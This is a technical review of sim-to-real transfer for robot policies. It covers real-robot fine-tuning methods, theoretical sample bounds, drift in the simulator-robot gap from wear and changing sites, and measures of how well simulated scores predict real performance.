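Within an hour of training on a real arm, the method reached 100% success at hammering a nail and pushing objects, and within two hours it reached 70% at inserting a table leg. The objects included a towel and a soft ball, both modeled in simulation as a rigid puck. Without training on the real arm, policies from the simulator did poorly on every task. Conventional fine-tuning learned more slowly and sometimes lost much of the policy's initial ability.

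### Relearning only the physics

*Simulation Distillation* (Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to robots that work from camera images or terrain maps. Its method, SimDist, trains a world model with separate parts. An encoder compresses what the robot senses into a short list of numbers, a dynamics model predicts how an action will change those numbers, and reward and value models score the predicted future. To act, the robot samples many action sequences, predicts the result of each and gives the most weight to those with the best scores.

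On the real robot, the training program freezes everything except the dynamics model, which it corrects by comparing the model's predictions with the next sensor readings. This needs no reward labels and can use failed trials as easily as successful ones. The frozen value model already provides an estimate of which early actions lead to success many steps later, so the robot doesn't have to learn this from scratch.

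The team tested SimDist on peg insertion, screwing in a table leg, and walking on foam and a slippery slope. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, it typically scored about twice as high as the best alternative. Before training on real data, the model predicted a firm foothold on the slope's Teflon surface. Afterwards it predicted the slip, and its average prediction error on a run it had not trained on fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The robot then chose movements that allowed for slipping.

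Freezing the encoder and the value model was essential. When the team let the encoder change, performance collapsed because the reward and value models received inputs unlike those they had been trained on. Letting the value model change made the robot lose its skill. The simulated data also had to include plenty of mistakes, because a planner considers many bad actions and its model has to predict their results. In simulated tests of peg insertion, success fell from 90% to 10% when the model had trained only on an expert's movements.

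Levy and colleagues say the frozen parts can limit final performance. Once the robot is good at the task, the simulator's value model may no longer distinguish a good attempt from a slightly better one. They suggest near-perfect success may require selective updates to the value model too. Mikami and colleagues' formula implies the same limit for partly frozen image networks. Freezing may therefore preserve the simulation advantage during the first hour but reduce performance somewhat after many more hours.

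The comparisons with conventional fine-tuning should be read with some caution. Conventional fine-tuning did badly in both projects, but several of the same researchers worked on both. As and colleagues made a standard algorithm work reliably by using slower policy updates and handling data carefully. Neither project compared its method with a baseline that included all of these changes, so part of the reported gain may come from poor baseline settings.

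### Simulated successes as demonstrations

In *SimLauncher*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) first train a policy in a detailed simulated copy of the workspace. They then record its successful runs in the simulator and on the real robot, and use both sets as demonstrations while training a new policy on the robot. The old policy also suggests actions during this training. At each step, the program usually takes whichever policy's suggestion the value network rates higher.

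The tasks were to place a banana on a scale, put toast in a toaster and grasp a can with a multi-fingered hand. The method reached 100% success on all three after 20 to 42 minutes of real training. After the same training time, two leading methods, each given 20 human demonstrations, had reached 53% to 82% and 20% to 65%, depending on the task. The comparison slightly favours the new method because the team made it at the first checkpoint where that method scored 100%. For the can, all the methods levelled off within 30 minutes, so simulation may mainly have saved time.

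Removing the real demonstrations hurt performance more than removing the simulated ones. Without real demonstrations, the value network gave real situations lower values, possibly because it had learned to associate success with simulated images. This resembles the disjoint case in co-training. In another test, the team gave a standard algorithm only one kind of demonstration. It did slightly worse with 20 simulated demonstrations than with 20 human ones, but 100 simulated demonstrations worked better than the 20 human ones.

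### Carrying over a way to explore

A policy that fails on the real robot can still collect useful data if it touches the right objects. In *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) use the simulator to train a varied set of policies for this purpose. Each policy earns reward for progress on the task and for behaving differently from the others. These policies then collect data on the robot, and a separate policy learns the task from that data.

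In one experiment, a robot arm had to push a puck to the edge of a surface. It learned the task in all six training runs when it used 15 exploration policies trained in simulation. When the team instead fine-tuned the policy that had solved the task in simulation, the arm failed in all six runs and its reward settled at a lower level. This shows that different uses of the same simulator can lead to very different final results, at least within the length of the experiment. It doesn't show that learning from scratch would have failed, because both versions had simulated training.

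A test between two simulators measured the effect of data quality separately from that of the starting policy. A robot had to touch a hanging ball and received a reward only when it succeeded. Both versions of the test trained a new task policy from scratch, but they used different policies to collect the data. The exploration policies touched the ball occasionally, which was enough for the new policy to learn the task. The policy that had solved the task in the first simulator never touched the ball in the second, so the new policy learned nothing from its data.

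The theory starts with a classic result known as the simulation lemma. Suppose that, for any state and action, the simulator's probabilities for the next state differ from the real ones by at most $\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$ (in total variation distance). If a task has $H$ steps with a reward between 0 and 1 at each, the policy that is best in the simulator loses at most

$$2H^2\epsilon_{\text{sim}}$$

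on the real robot, compared with the best possible policy. For a task with 20 steps and an error of 0.001, the loss is at most 0.8 out of a possible 20.

The remaining loss can be very hard to remove. Wagenmaker and colleagues describe a problem that works like a combination lock. At each step the robot chooses between two actions, and the best real policy always picks the first. The simulator is accurate until near the end, where an error makes the second action look better. A policy trained in the simulator therefore keeps choosing the second action, and small random changes to its choices almost never produce the unbroken run of first actions that would reveal the mistake. The number of real trials needed to find the best policy grows exponentially with the number of steps.

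Exploration policies avoid this problem because the simulator is right about how to reach the end. They go there directly, and the real robot discovers the error. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this works more generally if

$$\epsilon_{\text{sim}} \le \frac{\lambda}{64\,d\,H A^3},$$

where $\lambda$ measures how easily policies can reach every part of the simulated problem, $d$ describes the complexity of the physics and $A$ is the number of actions. The number of real trials then grows only polynomially, in proportion to $d^2H^{16}/\epsilon^8$ apart from a logarithmic factor, where $\epsilon$ is the acceptable loss.

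The simulator's required accuracy does not depend on $\epsilon$. A simulator that is good enough for exploration can therefore help the robot become far more accurate than the simulator. But the formula is not useful for planning an experiment, because halving the acceptable loss multiplies the number of trials needed for the guarantee by 256.

### Whether simulation only saves time

With unlimited trials, a robot that keeps trying random actions will eventually open the lock, so simulation only saves time, but it can save a great deal. If opening the lock takes 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, random actions succeed about once in a million trials. At 30 seconds per trial, a million trials would take almost a year of nonstop operation. With 30 choices, one success would take about a thousand years on average. In practice, a robot with a useful simulator would reach a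 level that a robot without one never would.

The peg insertion task from 2020 was much easier to explore. A conventional controller guided the arm towards the estimated position of the hole, so random variations had a reasonable chance of success. Learning from scratch took about an hour longer than training that began in simulation, and reached the same success rate in the familiar setup. Whether simulation only saves time therefore depends largely on how often an untrained robot gets useful experience.

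A person can solve an exploration problem without simulation by demonstrating the task or writing rewards for intermediate steps, as in the early hammering experiment. The methods Wu and colleagues used for comparison learned a good deal from 20 human demonstrations. Simulator training can therefore have a large advantage over learning from scratch but a much smaller one over a baseline that has some human help.

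### When an approximate simulator cannot help

Some theory gives a more pessimistic answer. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers a learner with data from one environment that must act in another, where the physics differs in unknown ways. In the worst case, any algorithm still needs a number of real samples on the order of

$$\frac{H^3 S A}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $S$ is the number of possible states. This is the same as the known limit for learning without the first environment, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that if the simulator could be wrong anywhere, the robot has to check every action in every state for itself.

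This is compatible with the exponential gain from exploration policies. Wagenmaker and colleagues compare their method with simple random exploration, while the pessimistic result compares transfer with the best possible algorithm for learning from scratch. They also assume a fairly accurate simulator, whereas the pessimistic result allows much larger errors. *Hybrid Transfer Reinforcement Learning* describes its limit as conservative and turns to narrower problems where the extra data can help.

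Coverage matters in the theory too. *A Unified Algorithmic Framework for Hybrid Reinforcement Learning in Tabular MDPs* (2026) constructs a difficult case in which the two environments differ only in the effect of the best action in certain states. In this case, $N$ samples from the first environment count as $N/C$, where $C$ is larger when the samples include those states less often. If $C$ is 1,000, a million simulated samples count as a thousand. Both results apply to problems with a limited number of states, so they can't predict how many trials a robot with a camera will need.

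A team can avoid the worst case if it knows something about where its simulator is wrong. SimDist assumes that the errors are mainly in the dynamics, and simulation-guided fine-tuning assumes that the simulator still ranks states sensibly. When those assumptions hold, the robot has much less to relearn. But the simulator's measure of progress may also be wrong. For example, a real part might jam in a position that looks almost finished in simulation, and the frozen value function would then keep steering the robot towards the jam.

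## How the gap between simulator and robot changes during use

A simulator that matches a robot well in its first week may match it badly a year later, even if nobody changes the simulator. Either of the two scores that make up the sim-to-real gap can move:

$$G = S(\text{policy, simulator}) - R(\text{policy, robot, surroundings}).$$

The gap is $S - R$, where $S$ is the score in simulation and $R$ is the score on the robot. Correcting the simulator changes only $S$, wear or a new site changes only $R$, and retraining the policy changes both. When a worn joint lowers $R$, the gap widens if the simulator had overstated the robot's performance, but moves closer to zero if the simulator had understated it. The gap can therefore shrink while the robot's performance gets worse.

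### Correcting the simulator from recorded motion

To correct a simulator, engineers usually run a policy on the robot, record the motion, and adjust the simulator until it reproduces the recording. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes three kinds of adjustment. The simplest is to change fixed physical parameters, such as joint friction. Another is to add a learned correction to the policy's commands before they reach the simulated joints. The most flexible is to correct the simulated motor torques 1,000 times a second.

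Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, took a Unitree G1 humanoid through a full cycle of correction. They first trained policies in simulation to copy athletic movements from videos of people, then ran them on the robot and recorded its motion. When they replayed the recorded commands in the simulator, the simulated robot drifted away from the recorded path. A second network then learned to adjust each command so that the simulated robot ended up where the real one had:

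$$s_{t+1} = f_{\text{sim}}\big(s_t,\; a_t + \Delta(s_t, a_t)\big).$$

Here $f_{\text{sim}}$ is the original simulator, $s_t$ the robot's state, $a_t$ the command and $\Delta$ the learned correction. If the real motors are weaker than the simulated ones, the network learns to weaken the commands, and the simulated robot fails at the same jumps as the real one. The team froze the correction, trained the policy further in the corrected simulator, and ran it on the real robot without the correction.

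The robot's average position error fell from 61.2 to 50.2 mm for a kick, and from 159 to 112 mm for a movement not used to train the correction. These errors were measured only on the robot, so they show that the policy improved but not how far the gap closed. Tests between simulators come closer to measuring the gap. On the hardest movements, the original policy's error was 116 mm in its own simulator, and 148 and 175 mm in two others that stood in for the real world. After correction and retraining, the error was 129 mm in both stand-ins. If the new policy's error in its own corrected simulator was still about 116 mm, the gap shrank from 32 and 59 mm to 13 mm.

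The learned correction also worked better than fitting physical parameters. When the team replayed one second of motion from another simulator, the error was 80.8 mm without correction, 77.6 mm with fitted parameters and 37.9 mm with the learned correction. Over a quarter of a second, all three errors were between 19 and 20 mm, so the benefit would not have shown up in a very short test.

A correction for all 23 joints would have needed more than 400 recordings of real motion, but the motors overheated and two robots broke during recording. The team instead corrected only four ankle joints, using 100 recordings. Such a correction describes the robot as it was when recorded, so a worn or replaced joint may require new recordings.

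### Rebuilding the scene from video

Video from the workplace can correct what the policy sees in simulation. In *DREAM* (Sato, Matsushima and colleagues, 2026), a person films the workspace for about a minute. A program reconstructs the scene in three dimensions, and a planning program generates demonstrations in it for fine-tuning a pretrained policy. The first demonstration was ready after 36 minutes for a task with one block and 95 minutes for a task with two pieces of fruit, mostly computer time. A team could therefore rebuild the simulator whenever someone rearranges the workspace.

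A new video would correct drift in how the scene looks but not in its physics, because the reconstruction provides only the images. The physics comes from a simple model of the robot, the movable objects and the surface they rest on. If the gripper pads had worn smooth, the rebuilt simulator would still give them their old grip. The method also assumes a static workspace, rigid objects and known camera positions.

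Replaying real actions in the simulated reconstruction can also test its physics. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), a company account, describes a box-packing example in which a robot and its simulated copy carried out the same sequence of actions with closely matching results. Repeating the replay every month would show whether the match was getting worse.

### Simulators learned from data

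A learned simulator predicts the robot's next state with a neural network, so it can be updated by training it on new recordings. But it tends to be accurate only for behaviour like that in its training data, which is why SimDist's model needed real data to predict slips on Teflon.

Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, trained versions of a published learned simulator on 200 seconds of walking by a simulated four-legged robot. The robot never fell, so the learned simulators had no examples of falling. Singh then trained policies inside three of these versions and tested them in a separate physics model, which stood in for the real robot. The robot fell in every test, although at most 0.2% of episodes in the learned simulators had ended in a fall.

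Adding new data can also make a learned simulator less useful. Singh took the published version, which could produce walking policies, and fine-tuned 18 copies on data from the separate physics model. All 18 got better at predicting the robot's state 0.02 and 0.16 seconds ahead, but only two got better at predicting it two seconds ahead, and 13 produced policies that failed to walk. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause this. Running a policy that could already walk in each copy was a better test of the copy's usefulness than its short-range error. The study used one robot model with one gait and no physical robot, but it shows that reducing a simulator's prediction error does not always make it better for training.

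Some teams alternate between retraining the simulator and the policy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes two such methods, VLAW and World-VLA-Loop, in which each new policy collects data that improves the simulator. This should keep the simulator accurate for what the policy currently does, but the data can't include failures the robot has never experienced. *RISE* (2026), which trains manipulation policies in a learned simulator, found that a substantial amount of real data was still essential.

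### How training the policy moves the gap

Whenever the policy changes, the change in the gap is

$$\Delta G = \Delta S - \Delta R.$$

Training in simulation is meant to raise $S$. If the real score rises by less, the gap widens, even though the robot has improved.

Suppose a team has 100 candidate policies. Their real scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and each simulated score differs from the real one by an independent error with the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, the candidate with the highest simulated score will on average be about 18 points above the typical candidate in simulation but only 9 points above it on the robot, because the other 9 points are simulator error. Picking this candidate improves the robot's performance but also widens the gap between simulated and real scores. Reinforcement learning searches through far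 more than 100 behaviours, so it has many more chances to find one whose simulated score is too high.

In extreme cases, the real score drops as the simulated one rises. The three policies in Singh's experiment that fell over in every test earned simulated rewards of 3.8 to 5.1, while a policy trained in the published simulator earned only 2.1 but fell over in just 10% of its tests. The failing policies had moved into states and commands six to eight times further from the training data than those of a working policy. *The Open Ant* (2026), on a four-legged research robot, reports that policies also exploited simulator errors in early attempts to transfer them to hardware.

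Optimizing a policy in an imperfect simulator doesn't always end this way. *Dream to Remember* (2026) trained a simulator on six hours of free play, in which a person steered a robot arm around a table, and kept the simulator fixed while policies trained in it. On the real arm, success rates on three tasks started at 50–55% and rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points. The free play took place on the same table as the tasks, so it probably covered most of the situations the policies reached. Recordings of flawless walking are a much poorer match for the situations a robot reaches while it is still learning to balance.

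Making the simulated training conditions harder in a realistic way can also narrow the gap. *From Festival Video to the Stage* (Shehata, 2026) describes how the company Arithmer taught a Unitree G1 a Japanese festival dance. Real robots misjudge their own position, often by a consistent amount, so one version of the training added such errors. The policy's simulated reward fell from about 40 to 35, but the robot danced unaided on a hard floor for 22 seconds. With the previous version, the robot had finished the dance only on a foam mat with a person steadying it. Each version had only a few trials, and the floors differed.

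Training on real data can push the gap in the opposite direction from training in simulation. As the policy learns to use real contacts and camera images, it may rely on details that the simulator gets wrong, so its simulated score can lag behind its real one. The *DREAM* results fit this pattern. Sato and colleagues trained three policies on real demonstrations of two tasks and tested them in the reconstruction and on the robot. In five of the six cases, the simulated success rate was 7 to 14 points lower than the real one, and in the sixth they were equal. With 15 real trials per case, each difference amounts to only one or two successes, but the simulated rate was never higher. If further real training widened this difference, the simulator would increasingly understate the robot's ability.

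### Heat, wear and replaced parts

A robot can change noticeably within a single working session. Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, tested a simulator-trained policy on a low-cost arm that lifts an object. The policy succeeded in all 20 trials when the joints were below 45°C, in 15 of 20 with the shoulder above 50°C, and in 14 of 20 with the wrist hot as well. If the simulator leaves out heat, the policy's simulated success rate stays the same, so the gap grows by 25 to 30 percentage points as the arm warms up, which tests on a cold arm would miss. The gap should shrink again as the arm cools.

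Measured temperatures can help correct the problem. Sagar and Senanayake trained a small network in simulation to adjust the policy's commands according to joint temperature, motor current and voltage. The network raised success with hot joints to 17 of 20 in both conditions. In simulation, ordinary domain randomization did not improve average performance under this kind of motor stress, while the small network added about 18 points. Knowing the robot's current condition may therefore help more than training one policy for every possible condition.

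Wear is slower and less reversible. Sagar and Senanayake cite a case in which researchers retested a two-armed robot after several weeks, found a sharp drop in success, and blamed wear in a few joints. *Stand Up, NAO!* (2025) covers a longer period, tracking how often small humanoids get back on their feet at robot soccer competitions. One team's success rate fell steeply in 2024, and most of the failures came from its two most worn robots. Without those two, the rate would have been around 90%. The team then changed how the motion compensates for joint errors, and the same robots did much better in 2025, although their hardware had deteriorated further. The stand-up motion is a programmed sequence of poses, so these results are evidence about worn hardware but not about learned policies.

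A robot's calibration can also change over time. In October 2026, Shehata recorded the dancing robot ending a 9.7-minute routine about 1.5 m behind where it began. The same policy had drifted less three months earlier. Shehata suspects a change in the calibration of the joints and motion sensor, but has not isolated the cause.

Some robots stay stable for months. *AutoEval* (2025) describes robot arms that test policies around the clock. When the team repeated its tests of one policy after two months, successes out of 50 went from 39 to 40 on one task, from 48 to 46 on another and from 4 to 1 on a third. The arms had limits on joint force and rested for 20 minutes every six hours, which probably reduced wear. But with 50 trials per task, a drop from 80% to 70% could easily have gone unnoticed.

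Replacing a part or the whole robot can change the gap between simulator and robot all at once. In *Physical Atari* (2026), researchers moved policies to a second copy of a game-playing robot after six hours of learning. Performance fell, then improved as learning continued. *SHOES* (2026) reports a larger change, putting shoes on a legged robot. Without shoes, the robot walked backward at 0.15 m/s under its simulator-trained policy, half the commanded speed, and the shoes visibly slowed it. After the policy was fine-tuned on the robot, the robot walked backward faster with shoes than it had without them under the original policy. Fine-tuning had made up for the effect of the shoes and apparently for some of the original gap.

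Engineers can use simulation to estimate which changes matter most. *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors* (2026) simulated ageing joints, heavy loads and heat at five levels of severity. Even for a policy designed to compensate for such errors, average success fell from 84.3% at the mildest level of extra load to 56.8% at the most severe. For one kind of heat-related drift, average success fell only from 92.4% to 84.8%. These numbers depend on how the researchers set the severity levels, but a similar test using a robot's own maintenance data could show which parts to check most often.

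### New sites and changing surroundings

A robot can also alter its own surroundings. *The Open Ant* describes a robot that ground fine dust from a wooden floor by walking on it repeatedly. The dust changed the friction under the robot's feet. A simulator set up for the clean floor would have become less accurate even if the robot itself had not changed.

Most evidence about new sites comes from companies' own anecdotes. In Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs*, Fauna Robotics says its robot handled almost every surface until it tripped on a very high-friction carpet. Fetch Robotics had assumed in its warehouse simulations that people would always walk to the nearest robot, but they didn't, which had a large effect on its algorithms' performance. *Simulation Didn’t Teach us This* (Sood, 2026), the robot maker Burro's account of eight years of deployments,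 also describes sensor interference and changing greenhouse conditions.

These accounts show what can go wrong but not how often, and companies may remember surprising failures better than moves that went smoothly. A new site can also be easier than the old one. Moving a robot from a cluttered room to a tidy one could raise its real-world score and narrow the gap without any improvement in the simulator. Seasonal changes in light or ground conditions could push the gap back and forth over a year.

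### Following one robot for months

Very few published studies seem to follow one robot's gap over months. Researchers usually measure it once, when they first move a policy to the robot. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teleoperation under Stochastic Delays* (2026), for example, an arm's tracking error was 0.037 m in simulation and 0.045 m on hardware. A single test can't show whether the gap will be the same after a year of work. The *AutoEval* comparison covers two months of real scores, and Shehata's covers three months of one policy's drift, but neither tracks simulated and real scores together.

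A longer study would need to keep copies of the first policy and the original simulator. Otherwise, changes in one part of the system can hide changes in another, as in this invented example:

| Test | Simulated success | Real success | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| January: first policy, original simulator | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| July: first policy, original simulator | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| July: new policy, original simulator | 76% | 84% | −8 points |
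| July: new policy, corrected simulator | 82% | 84% | −2 points |

A team that tested only its current policy in its current simulator would see the gap go from 10 points to −2 and might conclude that nothing was wrong. The second row shows that the robot or its surroundings had changed enough to lower the first policy's score by 10 points. The new policy then lowered the gap by 28 points, and the simulator correction raised it by 6. To find out whether wear or changes at the site caused the drop in score, the team could run the first policy there on a little-used robot of the same model. If that robot also scored 70%, the site would be the more likely cause.

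The team would need about 300 trials on each test date to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the real robot's success rate from 80% to 70%, at the 5% significance level. Spreading the trials over a normal working day would cover both cold and hot joints, though the team would have to avoid adding much wear through testing.

*Physical AI* recommends recording what the robot sensed, the intended action, the measured response, the hardware and software configuration, any human intervention and the verified outcome. A study of the gap should also record joint temperatures, battery charge, calibration dates, replaced parts, and the condition of the floor and lighting. Interventions matter because, if the team counts rescues as successes, the measured gap can stay constant while the robot gets worse and people rescue it more often.

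## When simulated scores predict performance on the robot

To learn whether a simulator can show which of two policies is better, a team has to run several policies both in the simulator and on the robot and compare the scores. Measuring the sim-to-real gap for one policy isn't enough. Researchers use four main measures for this comparison, and a simulator can do well on one and badly on another.

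### Four measures of predictive validity

Let $R_i$ be the success rate of policy $i$ on the robot and $S_i$ its success rate in the simulator, for $N$ policies. The mean absolute error is the average size of the sim-to-real gap, ignoring its sign:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |S_i - R_i|.$$

Pearson correlation measures how close the policies come to a straight line on a graph of simulated against real scores:

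$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}.$$

It runs from −1 to 1, where 1 is a perfect rising line. Adding 30 points to every simulated score, or halving them all, leaves it unchanged. Spearman rank correlation applies the same formula to the policies' ranks. If there are no ties, it simplifies to

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)},$$

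where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of policy $i$.

Spearman correlation counts a swap between two neighbours in the ranking the same whether they differ by one point on the robot or by 40. Mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, takes the size of the mistake into account:

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j\; |R_i-R_j|\cdot \mathbf{1}\big[(S_i<S_j)\neq(R_i<R_j)\big].$$

The last factor is 1 if the simulator and robot results rank two policies differently, and 0 if they rank them the same way. For each policy, the formula takes the largest gap in real-world performance among the pairs ranked differently, then averages these gaps over all policies. A simulator that makes no ranking mistakes scores 0.

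In this invented example, simulator A is badly wrong about the level of performance and right about the ranking, while simulator B is the reverse:

| | Robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 80% | 45% | 71% |
| Policy 2 | 75% | 38% | 74% |
| Policy 3 | 70% | 30% | 77% |
| Policy 4 | 65% | 20% | 70% |
| Mean absolute error | | 39 points | 5.5 points |
| Pearson correlation | | 0.997 | 0 |
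| Spearman correlation | | 1 | 0.2 |
| MMRV | | 0 | 0.06 |

Using simulator A, the team would choose the best policy, which fails 20% of the time. Using simulator B, it would choose policy 3, which fails 30% of the time. But estimates of the robot's failure rate based on simulator A would be far off.

Real simulators can behave much like simulator A. *YUBI-Real2Sim* (Nishizawa, Ohkawa and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies on each of three tasks in three workspaces, with 20 real and 80 simulated trials per policy. The simulated success rates were off by 31 percentage points on average, yet the policy that scored higher in simulation also scored higher on the robot in eight of the nine comparisons. In the ninth, one policy led by 74% to 38% in simulation, but the two were nearly tied on the robot, with 7 and 8 successes. Coin flips would get at least eight right only 2% of the time, though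 the nine results aren't independent, since the same three pairs of policies appear in each workspace.

The ranking could easily reverse where the simulated scores were close. In one workspace, the two policies for putting a roll of tape in a box succeeded 15 and 14 times out of 80 in simulation. The robot's wide-angle wrist cameras can see the ceiling, and when the team cut a hole in the simulated one, the counts became 1 and 9. Image-quality scores did not usefully predict such failures. The best of five methods correctly judged whether a ranking was reliable in 32 of 45 cases, while trusting every ranking would have been right in 35.

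### Five policies in three simulators

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares several simulators against the same robot. The study covers five pretrained policies that follow written instructions (three from the π0 family and two versions of GR00T) and nine tabletop tasks. It includes 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real trials. The team changed the conditions in four ways: the look of the scene, the layout, the wording of the instruction, and the objects themselves. It then ranked the policies separately under each kind of change. The Spearman correlations with the real rankings were:

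| Simulator | Look | Layout | Wording | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | Not tested | 0.40 |

These figures are less precise than they look. With five policies, a simulator whose scores were unrelated to real performance would still reach a correlation of 0.7 or more in about 12% of rankings. Each policy also had only five real trials per task and condition, or about 45 per condition across the nine tasks, so a success rate near 50% has a sampling error of around 7 percentage points. The difference between REALM and VLA-Arena could easily be noise. The variation within VLA-Arena is a better reason for caution. Its correlations ranged from zero to perfect, and a team that had checked only the wording condition would have trusted the simulator completely.

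The team also tested whether each simulator shows the same weaknesses as the robot. For each policy, they gave the most damaging kind of change a score of 1 and the least damaging a score of 0. On the robot, unfamiliar objects did the most harm, with an average score of 1.00, followed by layout at 0.68. REALM gave nearly the same values, 1.00 and 0.64. VLA-Arena gave 0.30 and 1.00, so developers relying on it would have worked on layout when unfamiliar objects were the bigger problem. For a safety test, matching the robot's weaknesses may matter more than matching the ranking of policies, since the purpose is often to find out what makes a robot fail.

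The team attributes the differences mainly to how realistic each simulator is, and less to small differences in the tasks. In REALM, the team replaced a banana with each of five other objects, including a carrot and a hot dog. The policies' success rates changed, but their ranking stayed the same. This test covered only one task, and the team gave the policies some extra training on each new object.

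### Fine-tuning with simulator data

A policy trained on real images may do badly in a simulator just because the simulated images look different. If this hurts some policies more than others, the simulated ranking partly reflects how well each policy handles the difference. The team therefore recorded a few demonstrations in REALM by remotely controlling the simulated robot, and fine-tuned each policy on them before testing it there.

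After the fine-tuning, the average rank correlation rose from 0.70 to 0.875, and MMRV fell from 0.030 to 0.015. The simulated pattern of weaknesses also came closer to the real one, with the Pearson correlation rising from 0.875 to 0.97. The policies' simulated scores did not always improve, and the π0 policies did worse on a cube-stacking task. The benefit therefore came more from a fairer comparison than from better performance.

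The team tried fine-tuning on 5, 10 and 20 simulated demonstrations per task, and 10 gave the best agreement between simulated and real results. With 20, the ranking was still reasonable, but the pattern of weaknesses matched reality less well than with no fine-tuning. The team suspects that the policies had begun to memorize each simulated task, so changes such as a reworded instruction no longer affected them. If so, a simulated test of those changes would miss weaknesses that it was meant to expose.

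All of this extra data came from the simulator. The study did not vary the amount of real data, so it doesn't show that real experience makes simulated tests more reliable. Training on real data might even make them less reliable, if a policy becomes so specialized in real images that it handles simulated ones worse. A team could lightly fine-tune a copy of each new policy in the simulator before testing it there. But the copy would then differ from the policy on the robot, and someone would have to check that the copy's simulated scores still predicted the original's real ones. The study itself seems to have compared simulated scores from fine-tuned policies with real scores from before the fine-tuning.

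Results from another simulator give some support for light fine-tuning. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes from video. Without any fine-tuning in the simulator, simulated scores had a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 with real scores over seven tasks. The correlation for a rival system, PolaRiS, was more than 0.59 lower in the same test. PolaRiS's developers recommend a little fine-tuning on its simulated data, but Ranawaka's team left this out to treat both systems alike.

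### Strong correlations and what produced them

SimFoundry's 0.911 is an average of correlations, each calculated from three or five policies. Ranawaka and colleagues tested five pretrained policies on the four easier tasks and used three policies fine-tuned on real demonstrations for the three harder ones, so that the scores would not all be near zero. With three policies, even unrelated scores have a Pearson correlation above 0.9 about 14% of the time. The MMRV of 0.018 is reassuring, because it means the policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order had similar real scores. When they scored the separate steps of each task rather than only the final outcome, the mean correlation rose from 0.90 to 0.95, probably because a single hard step can make very different policies look equally bad.

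*WorldComposer* (Lu, Shen et al., 2026) reports a similar figure, 0.91, for four types of policy at four levels of difficulty. The tasks were setting tableware, opening a microwave and folding cloth, and the hardest level combined unfamiliar scenes with unfamiliar objects. Real success rates, averaged over the tasks, ranged from 10% to 87%. The simulated scores differed from the real ones by 8 percentage points on average and ranked the four policy types correctly at every level, apart from one tie in the simulator.

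However, the simulated and real scores come from different trained networks. Lu and colleagues trained each type of policy on 100 simulated demonstrations for the simulated tests, and separately on 50 real demonstrations for the real tests. The correlation therefore shows that a type of policy that does well in the simulator after training on simulated data tends to learn well from real data too. This helps with choosing a training method, but it is weaker evidence about whether a simulator can test a finished policy before release.

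Scores from a learned simulator can also correlate strongly with scores on the robot. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) trained a video-prediction network for each task on about 600 recordings of a person moving a real robot, which took roughly six hours to collect. They then ran four types of policy, at several stages of training, both inside the network and on the robot. The simulated and real scores rose together on all four tasks, though the simulated scores were slightly too high on three of them.

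Two features of this test made it easier for simulated scores to predict performance on the robot. All 20 starting positions for each task came from the simulator's own training data, so the simulator was not tested far from that data. Including half-trained policies also probably widened the range of scores, and telling a half-trained policy from a finished one is much easier than choosing between two good ones. Wang and colleagues appropriately conclude only that a policy that does substantially better in the simulator will probably also do better on the robot.

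*Contact-Anchored Policies* (Cui, Rayyan and colleagues, 2026) ran a check closer to a developer's real problem, comparing four successive versions of a policy for picking up objects in 250 real and 5,000 simulated trials. The person running the robot had not seen the simulated results, so those results could not influence how that person judged the real trials. Simulated and real success rates rose and fell together closely, although with four versions even a perfect match in order would happen by chance one time in 24. The rates themselves were also close. The team's policy succeeded in 80% of simulated trials and 83% of real ones, while π0.5 succeeded in 21% and 25%.

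One version often failed to lift objects high enough, and simulated trials led Cui and colleagues to notice that many training recordings contained almost no movement after the grasp. They removed those frames, and the next version did better.

This simulator has 915 different objects and constantly changing scenes, but little effort went into making it look realistic. Its success seems to conflict with the view that a simulator's predictive accuracy depends largely on visual realism, but the policy being tested may explain the difference. It was trained on recordings from 289 real environments, and at the start of each trial it was given the exact point in space where it should touch the object. A policy that has to find the right object from a written instruction depends much more on how the scene looks.

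### Nine policies that mostly fail

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *A Toolkit for Robot Process Assessment*, found much weaker agreement. Their toolkit, PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5, uses a neural network to estimate from video how far a robot has got with its task. They applied it to nine policies with results on the simulated and real versions of the RoboDojo benchmark. The rank correlation between simulated and real results was 0.58 for success rates and only 0.18 for the furthest point each policy reached.

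The simulator identified the best policy, π0.5, but gave almost no reliable information about the other eight. On the robot, π0.5 succeeded in 17% of trials and the others in 0% to 5%. If each policy had about 170 trials, which would fit most of the percentages, those eight had between zero and eight successes each, and a few lucky trials could rearrange most of the ranking. The Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.71 across all nine policies, but only 0.19 without π0.5.

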